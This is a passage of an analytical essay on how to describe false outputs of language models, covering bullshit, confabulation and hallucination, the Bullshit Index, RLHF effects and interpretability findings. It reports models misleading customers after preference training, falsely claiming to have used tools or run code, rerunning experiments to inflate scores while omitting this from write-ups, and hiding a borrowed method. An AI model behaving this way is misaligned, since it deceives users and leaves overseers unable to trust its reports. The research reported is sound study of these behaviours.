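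Wyatt illustrates the last reason with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds serious flaws that the author had missed. Most people would call only the list bullshit, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to call both bullshit. They could compare the review to a perfect counterfeit banknote, but a counterfeit cheats whoever ends up holding it, and it is hard to see whom the review has cheated.

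Cova, in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, defends a test of this kind. A claim is bullshit if it looks interesting at first but much less so on closer inspection. In an example that Wyatt retells, a waiter in Nice describes a dish as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and the customer gets sardines in oil. The name does correspond to what is on the plate, so Cova thinks indifference to truth can't be the essence of bullshit. In Wyatt's own, simpler version, a claim offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims.

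The wrong birthday doesn't help anyone find out when Kalai was born, so it is bullshit by Wyatt's test. But so is the answer of a careful librarian who copies the date from a register with a misprint. A lucky guess seems to escape the label because it gives the user the right date, even though nothing supported it. The table compares how the accounts treat three ways a model might answer the birthday question.

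| Account | Wrong guess | Lucky right guess | Wrong date from a faulty source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks, Humphries and Slater | Bullshit | Bullshit | Bullshit |
| Cohen | No | No | No |
| Fisher | Bullshit | Bullshit | No |
| Wyatt | Bullshit | No | Bullshit |

Fisher's verdicts fit the ordinary idea best, because they depend on whether the speaker guessed, not on whether the guess was lucky. Their drawback is that a model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is also bullshitting if it has run no check, even if the answer draws on thousands of documents.

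Fisher mentions a rival definition of bullshit, speaking without adequate evidence, that avoids this problem. It covers the birthday guesses, whether right or wrong, and probably doesn't cover "Paris". But it makes "bullshit" mean little more than "baseless", and it doesn't require the speaker to be indifferent to the truth.

### Whether training for accuracy amounts to concern

Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, disputes both the philosophy and the account of the technology. Actors rehearsing a script and people singing along to a song are indifferent to the truth of the words, but they aren't bullshitting. Routledge concludes that Frankfurt's concept requires an ulterior motive, which chatbots lack. The examples show only that bullshitting takes more than indifference to truth, and the missing condition needn't be a motive. It could be that someone takes the words as information,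 as the user who asked for Kalai's birthday did and nobody does with an actor's lines.

The stronger objection is that models can track truth indirectly. A compass responds only to a magnetic field, but it helps people find north. The most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. How well likelihood tracks truth depends on the training text and the fine-tuning.

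The compass analogy is better than Routledge may have intended, because a compass becomes unreliable near the magnetic poles but its needle still points somewhere. A model's probabilities likewise yield some date even for a person who hardly appears in its training text. But tracking truth as a by-product of likelihood doesn't refute Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who had already said that bullshitters can be right more often than chance.

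Step 3 of the argument no longer holds when developers reward right answers, because they are then selecting partly for truth. An exam candidate who guesses B hopes that B is right, whereas Fisher's politician has no such hope about the townspeople. If DeepSeek-V3's training gave credit for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones, its guess resembles the candidate's, because getting the date right would have mattered in training. But nothing would have taught the model to avoid presenting a guess as knowledge.

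That changes which part of Frankfurt's account fits. Hicks, Humphries and Slater keep his first condition, indifference to truth, and treat his third, the intent to give a false impression of what one is doing, as optional. But indifference to truth fits badly for a model trained like the exam candidate. The user does get a false impression of what kind of answer she has received, as in the third condition, but we have no evidence that the model intended this.

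None of this shows that the model cares about truth as a scientist might. If caring requires feelings or interests of one's own, training for accuracy may never produce it, and "indifferent" will apply equally to a chatbot that invents references and to one that never does. The word is more informative if it means that the truth has little effect on the system's output. The size of that effect varies, and researchers can measure it.

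### The dispute in universities

Much of the argument about the word "bullshit" is about students. Routledge thinks it encourages universities either to ban AI from coursework and try to catch offenders, or to retreat to supervised exams. He would rather they teach students to question what chatbots tell them. He suggests narrower words, such as "botsplaining" for explanations that sound confident but have no basis. *Bullshit Universities* disagrees and argues for smaller classes and committed teachers instead of AI teaching. *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism* replies that this use of Frankfurt confuses human intentions with the "statistical, accuracy-driven nature" of generative AI. But "accuracy-driven" goes too far, since pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true.

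Tigard adds that there may be no need to stand in the way of uses of AI that benefit people and do no harm.

Some hope the word "bullshit" will deter students, and others fear it will distort policy, but neither side offers much evidence for its prediction about readers. Routledge cites a survey in which 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment in 2025, up from 53% in 2024. If the label deterred many students, the effect was too small to stop that rise. Even if the word did discourage cheating, it could still misdescribe the model.

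### Rewarding the appearance of knowledge

Training a model on human preferences seems less likely to make it sensitive to truth than marking its answers for correctness. Developers show human raters pairs of replies, train a second model to predict which reply they will prefer, and adjust the chatbot to score highly with that second model. According to *The Polite Liar*, raters favour full, polished answers and mark down replies that admit uncertainty, so the chatbot learns to look knowledgeable. The paper calls the result "structural indifference". Under its definition, a system without a mind can produce bullshit, because a statement counts as bullshit when its effect on the audience, rather than the evidence for it, determines how firmly the system presents it.

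In one of its examples, a model gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM. When the user asked whether it was sure, it apologised and admitted it had no access to the time. In a weaker example, a coding assistant wrote a program using a library that doesn't exist, but the user had called the library "hypothetical" in the request.

The paper adds that good calibration wouldn't be enough, because a model that is only 60% confident that Thomas Newcomen invented the steam engine can still name him without qualification.

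Truth does play some part in the reward. *The Polite Liar* notes that Anthropic included truthfulness among the principles it used in training. Raters also know some of the answers, and can mark down a reply that puts Paris in Germany. They are much less likely to spot a wrong birthday for a computer scientist unless they look it up. So preference training may produce indifference to truth mainly on obscure subjects, where models also invent most. The paper proposes that raters reward appropriate uncertainty and penalise unjustified claims.

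### The Bullshit Index

*Machine Bullshit* tests a similar idea by experiment. For a set of statements, its researchers compare a model's belief p, from 0 to 1, with its claim y, which is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. They take the belief from the probability the model gives to an answer when they put the question to it separately as multiple choice. The index is

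BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The correlation between belief and claim is r. The index is near 0 when claims depend closely on beliefs and near 1 when they hardly depend on them.

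The following made-up example has four statements and three speakers with the same beliefs.

| Statement | Belief | Sincere speaker | Unconcerned speaker | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | True | True | False |
| B | 0.8 | True | False | False |
| C | 0.2 | False | False | True |
| D | 0.1 | False | True | True |
| Correlation r | | 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Index | | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

For the sincere speaker, μ₁ is 0.85, μ₀ is 0.15, σ is about 0.354 and q is 0.5, which gives r = (0.7 / 0.354) × 0.5 ≈ 0.99. The contrarian has the same index, but the researchers classify this as lying because the correlation is negative. An honest mistake also scores low, because the claim matches what the speaker believes, even though the belief is false.

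The main experiment used the Marketplace dataset, 1,200 scenarios in which a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The customer asks for a particular feature but can see only the prices. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or left this open. They tested Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference training, here aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

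| What the chatbot knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way, with its index rising by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The multiple-choice answers suggested that the models could still identify the facts about the products almost as well as before, but that their statements depended less on that information.

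### Four types of bullshit

The researchers also had another language model, o3-mini, look for four kinds of misleading language, using Marketplace and two other datasets, BullshitEval and Political Neutrality. BullshitEval places each of 100 assistant roles, such as a car salesperson or a financial adviser, in four situations with six kinds of question each, making 2,400 scenarios. Political Neutrality covers political opinions, conspiracy theories and universal rights. The last three columns give the reported increases after RLHF.

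| Type | Meaning | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language without substance | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague phrases that avoid commitment | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

An invented fact would count as an unverified claim. A financial adviser palters by truthfully mentioning a fund's strong past returns while leaving out its high risks. In Marketplace, paltering also became more harmful. Its estimated effect on how well customers' choices served them went from −0.49 to −0.89, while the effect of unverified claims stayed about the same. Customers were happier with the trained model's advice even though it misled them more often, and more than 80% of its replies received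 the top satisfaction rating.

The increases are much smaller outside Marketplace, and the types are hard to identify reliably. Agreement between the people who labelled replies was only 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority label 70% to 90% of the time, but that label means less when individuals disagree so much.

Asking models to reason step by step didn't reliably reduce bullshit. The researchers tested this on BullshitEval with models including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which their developers have since replaced. Empty rhetoric and paltering consistently increased, by 20.9% and 11.5% respectively for GPT-4o-mini. Most models used fewer weasel words. Unverified claims rose by 16.4% for Claude but fell for Gemini and Llama. Telling models to serve both the user and a company with conflicting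 interests had a worse effect, increasing all four types of bullshit.

Neither prompt significantly changed the index, which was already 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. However, these values don't match the correlations printed beside them. The correlation given for GPT-4o-mini, −0.48, would make its index 0.52. All six printed correlations are ten times too large for their index values, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

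The high scores may also have a cause other than indifference to truth. The researchers calculated them only from scenarios in which the prompt revealed a weakness, such as a fund's high risks. A model that understood every prompt would have similar beliefs throughout, so its claims would have little variation in belief to follow. If it also disclosed every weakness, all its claims would be the same, q would be 0 or 1, and the correlation would be undefined.

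### Indifference or deception

A more basic problem is that the index can classify a liar as indifferent to the truth. A dishonest car dealer calls all his cars good, including the wrecks, with a few random exceptions, whereas the contrarian in the example would call the good cars bad. The dealer's claims hardly depend on his beliefs, so his index is close to 1, even though he knows exactly which cars are wrecks and is lying about them.

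The Marketplace results could have the same explanation, because a model that knew the truth and said "yes" more often after RLHF could produce about the same increase in the index. Suppose Llama-3-8b understood its information perfectly, so that its belief was 1 when the product had the feature, 0 when the product lacked it and 0.5 when the model had no information. If every reply other than "yes" counts as 0, the percentages in the table give an index of 0.37 before RLHF and 0.67 after. That rise of 0.30 is close to the 0.285 that the researchers measured on their original test data.

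*Machine Bullshit* partly accepts this overlap. It describes the false "yes" as deception, and starts from the version of Frankfurt's idea in which bullshitters want to manipulate people. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* also quotes Frankfurt as saying that such speakers care mainly about whether the manipulation works. The index shows how loosely a model's claims are tied to its beliefs. A loose tie is compatible with indifference, selective lying or a trained habit of saying "yes", so the index can't show whether the model aims to manipulate people.

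The results for each condition are more informative than the index. A model that says "yes" when it has been told "no" is doing something close to lying, if it is capable of lying. A model that says "yes" with no information much more closely resembles Frankfurt's bullshitter, and a chatbot that makes up a birthday. These uninformed "yes" answers rose from about a fifth of cases to more than four-fifths. This is good evidence that rewarding immediate satisfaction can teach a model to fill gaps with whatever pleases the customer, though it doesn't show how DeepSeek-V3's training affected its answers about Kalai.

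The index couldn't settle the birthday case either. If the model gave every date the same probability, σ would be zero and the formula would be undefined.

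## Hallucination and confabulation: whether the clinical terms fit

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without an outside stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Nothing like this seems to have happened when DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, since the question reached the model intact. The word fits slightly better when a model describes a dog in a photograph that has no dog in it, because that is at least an error about an input. But a device can make that kind of error without perceiving anything, as a smoke alarm does when it goes off in clean air.

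Confabulation is a better candidate, because it concerns what people say and remember. *Stranger than Fiction*, on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, whose memory is poor because of damage to the front of his brain. He correctly reports that he is married with four children, but when asked how long he has been married, he answers "4 months", when the truth is 30 years. Asked how he could have four children after four months, he says that they are adopted, which is also false. His first false answer is a primary confabulation, and the adoption story is a secondary confabulation because it defends the first answer against a challenge. Henry believes both answers, so he is not lying.

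### What clinicians mean by confabulation

A clinical trial, *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, defines confabulation as generating false memories without intending to deceive. Patients have a strong feeling of being right and resist correction. The trial lists four types:

- intrusions, which are false details that slip into a memory test;
- momentary confabulations, which are false remarks in conversation, like Henry's;
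- fantastic confabulations, which have no basis in reality or logic;
- behaviourally spontaneous confabulations, which patients act on, as when a retired patient gets dressed for work.

Clinicians also separate provoked confabulations, which answer a direct question, from spontaneous ones, which occur without prompting (*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* uses this division). "03-07" would be provoked. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* notes that a number of cases fit neither category.

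People who say that language models confabulate usually have gap-filling in mind, which is only one explanation of one type of clinical confabulation. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Karl Bonhoeffer described a "confabulation of embarrassment" in 1901, in which a patient covers a gap in memory with something made up. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* reports that gap-filling seems to account for some momentary confabulations but has no association with the behaviourally spontaneous kind. Other theories attribute confabulation to real memories that the patient places at the wrong time, or to the failure of a filter that normally keeps thought in step with present reality.

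### How far the likeness goes

The likeness is fairly good for that one type. The birthday reply answered a direct question, sounded plausible and came from a system that probably lacked the fact. Nothing suggests an intention to deceive. The scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues blame for guessing are even a rough counterpart to the embarrassment Bonhoeffer described, since both make any answer more attractive than none.

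"Confabulation" also fits lucky guesses better than "error" does. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues, against the standard definition of confabulation as false memory, that a confabulation can be accurate. On that view, a birthday that DeepSeek-V3 guessed correctly could still be a confabulation.

Clinical confabulation can follow lesions in more than 20 brain areas, but healthy people confabulate too, so the most obvious difference, the model's lack of brain damage, matters less than it seems to. A more important difference is that Henry has lost something he once knew, whereas DeepSeek-V3 may never have learned Kalai's birthday. Henry's false memories are also about his own life. The clinical trial restricts memory confabulations to the patient's own past and plans, which excludes a stranger's date of birth. Confabulating patients also resist correction, whereas a chatbot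 will often apologise and withdraw a date as soon as a user objects.

The remaining point of comparison is awareness. Henry does not notice that anything is missing. If a model contains a signal that it lacks a fact but invents one anyway, the comparison with Henry is weaker. Researchers have looked for such a signal.

### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied two small Gemma 2 models from Google and repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an item known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

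They then examined the models' activations with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations down into a sum of a few "directions" from a very large dictionary. Each direction often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone. For each direction, they measured how often it was active on the last token of a name, and computed

s = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

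A direction with s = 1 would be active on every unknown name and on no known one. To find general signals, they chose the direction with the highest minimum score across the four kinds of item, and ran the same search in reverse for known names. The "unknown" direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The "known" direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".

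A signal that merely accompanies ignorance might have no effect on the answer, so Ferrando and colleagues changed it. They added a multiple of a direction d to the model's activations x while it processed a question:

x_new = x + αd

The chat version of the smaller Gemma model normally declined some of 100 questions about unknown items. With the "unknown" direction added, it declined nearly all of them, and it also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when the model's weights were altered so that no part of it could write to that direction. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it did lead the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had normally declined to answer about. Effects in the larger Gemma and in Llama were similar but weaker. The additions were also very large, about twice the size of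 the activations themselves, so the results show what the signal can do when forced, and less about how much it does in ordinary use.

When a model recalls a fact about a name, early layers combine the parts of the name on its last token, and later components called attention heads retrieve the fact from there. The "unknown" direction made these heads attend less to the name, so it interferes with recall as well as making refusal more likely.

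Two further results bear on awareness. When the researchers asked the smaller Gemma model whether it was sure it knew an item, it leaned towards "yes" even for items it knew nothing about, so its explicit answer did not match its internal signal. In an older Gemma model, they found a direction that was active just before an answer and helped to predict whether the answer would be wrong. Given one wrong and one right answer, it ranked the pair correctly about 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. The same direction was active on news reports saying that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The prediction tests left out refusals, so the model had answered every question, in some cases inventing facts despite a weak internal sign of uncertainty.

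### A default refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, and described it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more readable approximation of the model out of "features", which are roughly like Ferrando and colleagues' directions. They traced which features influenced which, then tested the result by changing features in the real model.

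When given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with "Pickleball". The name referred to no particular person, and a sport is the most likely kind of word to come next. When asked as an assistant which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him.

The refusal came from a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. Features that represent a known person or a known answer suppress them, which lets the assistant answer. For Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and Haiku correctly answered "Basketball".

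This arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy but inactive for Batson. The table shows the effect of changing these features.

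| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Raised "known answer" features | A seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Lowered "known answer" features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Raised "unknown name" features | No refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Raised "known answer" features | An invented answer |
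| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Lowered "known answer" features a great deal | Eventually a refusal |

The third row is a problem for the account, because an unfamiliar-name signal should have pushed Haiku towards refusing. Lindsey and colleagues also had to make large changes to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

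Even so, Karpathy's case suggests a good hypothesis about Kalai's. Kalai's name appears on many papers and his birthday on few web pages, if any. A model could easily recognise the name and answer as a result. Nobody has tested this in DeepSeek-V3.

Later work supports the view that recognition is different from knowledge. An undated forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, looked for shared recognition features across languages. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet changing the recognition features still had its usual effect. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* reports a circuit that may be a related mechanism.

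If these accounts are right, the theory that confabulation occurs when a filter fails fits language models better than the gap-filling theory, which is the wrong one to borrow. Pretraining instils a constant pressure to produce a plausible answer, which a check sometimes stops. However, the filter in a patient's brain sorts out which memories concern the present, which Haiku's "can't answer" features do not do.

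It also means that "no awareness of the gap" is only partly right for models. There is often an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar, but these experiments can't show whether models are aware of it.

### False accounts of their own work

The likeness to Henry is closer when a model talks about itself. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, it answered 95. Asked how, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in schools. Its features show that it used a different method. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, another worked out that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and together they gave 95.

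The explanation is false, but there is no sign that the model had access to the true one. It learned to add through adjustments to its weights, and learned to explain addition from text in which people explain how they add. Healthy people do something similar. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings, tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, and said they chose it for the quality of the fabric.

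Haiku's accounts of harder sums are less innocent. Asked to work out an expression containing cos(23423), which it can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers saw no sign of a real calculation, though their method could have missed one. They call this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. When they added that a user had got 4 by hand, Haiku worked backwards from that answer. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it reported the cosine as 0.8. Whenever the researchers changed the user's answer, the working changed to match. A wrong suggestion made no difference to Haiku's final answer for a square root it could compute.

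In 2025 the research group Transluce reported many false claims of this kind from a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run some, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. In another conversation it gave a number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that it was not, o3 blamed a copying mistake and said it could no longer recover the original. Like Henry's claim that his children were adopted, this explained away a contradiction.

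Transluce suggested a cause that makes the comparison with confabulation even closer. OpenAI's system discards a model's private reasoning after each reply, so o3 no longer has that reasoning when a user later asks how it reached an answer. This is a gap in memory about the speaker's own past, and o3 filled it with what a human programmer might truthfully have said.

In other cases that look similar from the outside, the model's written reasoning is evidence against confabulation. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini tasks that were beyond it, such as carrying out a long algorithm exactly as written, and it claimed to have done them. They note that when a model has no written reasoning, one often can't tell whether such a claim comes from hallucination, a habit of pleasing the user or deliberate deception. In o3-mini's reasoning, they frequently found what they describe as intentional deception.

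The same doubt arises about newer models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised chips to invent a better training method. Neither came close to matching a recent human method that they had not seen. When they struggled to make progress, both repeated almost identical training runs so that chance variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

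The transcripts show that both models had recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 had described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". From the write-ups alone, one could say that the models had filled the gap left by a disappointing result with a success story. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, based its method on the human one, which it had apparently memorised. It searched the code for the method's name, and then didn't mention it in the write-up.

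Owen and Bye leave open whether the inflated results reflect cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. They also point out that the write-ups' claims of novelty were not directly untrue, because the write-ups misled mainly by omission. "Confabulation" fits these cases badly, since the omitted information was in the models' own transcripts, whereas Henry had no such record to consult.

So the useful test is whether the truth was available to the model when it gave the false account. It was available to Fable 5 and Sol, but apparently not to Haiku when it described carrying the 1, and perhaps not to o3 when it explained the lost prime.

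### Answers that a person made up

If models and people fill gaps in the same way, their inventions might look alike. To test hallucination detectors more realistically, Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, had a non-expert answer questions about subjects such as medicine, finance and programming from memory. Marín paired each of the 212 invented answers with a correct one of similar length. Most test sets consist of answers that a model wrote under instructions to be wrong, and a detector may be picking up traces of those instructions.

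The inventions took three forms:

- Some kept the vocabulary of the field and got the facts wrong. An answer about a Roth IRA, an American retirement account, included a flat 15% withdrawal tax that does not exist.
- Some kept the form of a correct explanation and changed its content. An answer about GROUP BY, a database command that combines rows, described it as splitting up work between computers.
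- Some borrowed a mechanism from a neighbouring subject. An answer about the gene-editing tool CRISPR described the repair of misfolded proteins.

Marín then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same questions, and added 500 pairs from HaluEval, a test set whose false answers came from ChatGPT. Marín compared them using four programs that turn a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar wording and topics get similar lists. A simple detector picks whichever of two answers is more similar to the question. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the ranges across the four programs.

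| Who wrote the false answers | Detector picks the correct answer | Similarity of false answer to correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert, from memory | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |
| Claude, told to write falsehoods | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |
| ChatGPT, for HaluEval | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |

The person's inventions were about as hard to detect as Claude's, and much harder than HaluEval's. Detection accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. It was 87.8% where answers explain how something in the world works, but only 56.9% where they follow a fixed template, as in programming.

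This is useful to anyone building a detector, but it is weak evidence that models confabulate. All 212 answers came from one English speaker, whose habits may be unusual. More importantly, Marín compared that person with a model deliberately writing falsehoods, not with one that had made something up while trying to answer. If sincere and deliberate inventions are about equally hard to detect, we can learn little from the text about the state of mind behind it.

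The non-expert probably wasn't confabulating in the clinical sense either. Like an exam candidate who fills in every blank, they knew they couldn't answer the questions and wrote down whatever came to mind. Henry, by contrast, believes what he says about his marriage.

Marín's own definition, one of several competing technical ones, would also exclude the birthday. It applies "confabulation" only to answers that don't look like plausible replies, and a wrong date looks as plausible as the right one.

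### Objections to both words

One objection to "hallucination" is that language models perceive nothing, which is true of chatbots that only handle text. "Confabulation" avoids this objection, but in its clinical sense it implies that the speaker remembers, believes and feels sure, and we have no better evidence that a model does any of these than that it perceives.

Researchers who prefer "confabulation" tend to drop those parts of the clinical definition. Wang and colleagues say they follow clinical usage, but their broad sense of the word fits only momentary confabulations, not fantastic ones, which are neither coherent nor convincing. It also omits sincerity, which separates a confabulation from a good lie.

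In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleague Kristoffer Nielbo objected in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that "hallucination" is inaccurate for AI and stigmatising, because it links a software fault with mental illness. Most people who hear voices already face prejudice, and associating them with unreliable chatbots could add to it. The objection about stigma also applies to "confabulation", which names a symptom of brain injury and dementia. That word may do less harm because fewer people know it, but this also makes it less useful in a newspaper.

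The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses "confabulation" in its 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI, and treats "hallucination" and "fabrication" as colloquial terms for the same thing. The guidance records a concern that both colloquial terms attribute human characteristics to software. "Confabulation" seems open to the same objection, since only people confabulate in the ordinary sense.

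"Fabrication", the favourite term in the survey that Kim and colleagues cite, does not imply illness. But people also use it for forged evidence and invented alibis, so it can suggest deliberate deceit, which "confabulation" rules out.

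## Which description predicts the model's behaviour and points to a remedy

The descriptions compared so far are more useful if each one rules out some test results. Suppose a model has given a wrong birthday. Researchers can ask again in the same words, rephrase the question, reward the model for abstaining, look inside it for a signal that conflicts with the answer, or supply the missing date. The table shows the results they would expect under each description.

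| Test | Error (a rewarded guess) | Lie | Bullshit | Confabulation (as Kim and colleagues define it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | The answer varies | A competent liar repeats it | The answer may vary | Either |
| Rephrase neutrally | Only luck recovers the truth | The truth returns once the motive is gone | No steady improvement | The answer stays wrong |
| Reward abstention | The model abstains mainly where it would have been wrong | Little change while the motive lasts | The model abstains on easy and hard questions alike | No clear prediction |
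| Look inside | A sign of uncertainty | The true answer, which the model avoids | Signals that have little effect on the answer | No usable true answer |
| Supply the fact | The answer improves | No help, since the model already had it | Little help | The answer improves |

The table has no column for "hallucination" because the term, in its broad modern sense, covers any fluent falsehood, so no result could count against it. "Error" on its own has the same problem, so its column uses Kalai and colleagues' account, in which models guess because guessing is rewarded.

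### Asking again

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned the first test into a measurement. They sample several replies to one question, usually ten, and group the replies that mean the same thing. Two replies belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model judges. They then calculate how widely the replies spread over the groups:

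SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here c is a group and P(c) is the probability that a reply falls into it. When a developer doesn't reveal the model's probabilities, the share of sampled replies in each group serves as an estimate.

Take ten made-up replies to a question about someone's birthday.

| Meaning | Replies | Share | −P ln P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July ("03-07", "July 3rd" and so on) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
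| 15 June | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 1 January | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| 9 March | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| 20 May | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| 12 August | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The total is 1.609, the natural logarithm of 5, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely dates. Ten replies can score from 0, if they all have the same meaning, to 2.303, if they all give different dates. A model that spread its probability evenly over the days of the year would have a true entropy of about 5.9, but its ten replies could still score no more than 2.303. DeepSeek-V3's three dates score 1.099, the maximum for three replies.

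Grouping answers by meaning makes this method better than measuring variation in wording, but the grouping can go wrong. When the researchers asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for entropy calculated from wording and 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true. The models were small or medium-sized and are now old. In a test closer to the birthday case, a discrete version of semantic entropy also did better than simpler checks on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online.

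### Errors that repeat

Some wrong answers don't vary when a model is asked the same question again. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more replies to each question a model had answered wrongly, and called the error self-consistent if every reply meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly.

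Semantic entropy ranked errors above correct answers 82% to 92% of the time when the errors varied, but only 36% to 54% of the time when they were self-consistent. This gap is partly true by definition, because an answer that never varies has an entropy of about zero, and no correct answer can score lower. Probes of the models' activations also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is less predictable. Adding a probe of a second model helped. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one.

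Reasoning before answering seems to make repetition more common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that the weights were identical. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the particular answer a. If all ten dates in the example above are wrong, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / 90, or about 0.16. DeepSeek-V3's three dates give 0. With reasoning on, C rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of maths problems. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The problems were mathematical or multiple-choice, so the effect on birthdays could differ.

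Asking again therefore helps identify the cause of an error only when the answers differ. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates are good evidence that it had no settled answer. If it had given the same wrong date three times, that could have been a lie, a misprint learned from a web page, or a guess that the model's reasoning steered the same way each time.

### Rephrasing the question

Kim and colleagues built their definitions around the second test, after auditing all 91 text-based papers from 2021 to 2025 with "hallucination" in the title at five leading conferences. Of these papers, 35% defined a hallucination as a confident error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as a departure from a source and 4% as an inconsistency. By the audit's filters, about 15% of the papers separated hallucination from uncertainty or used one as a proxy for the other, and then concluded that a model needed outside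 knowledge. Most of those did not check whether another phrasing would remove the error.

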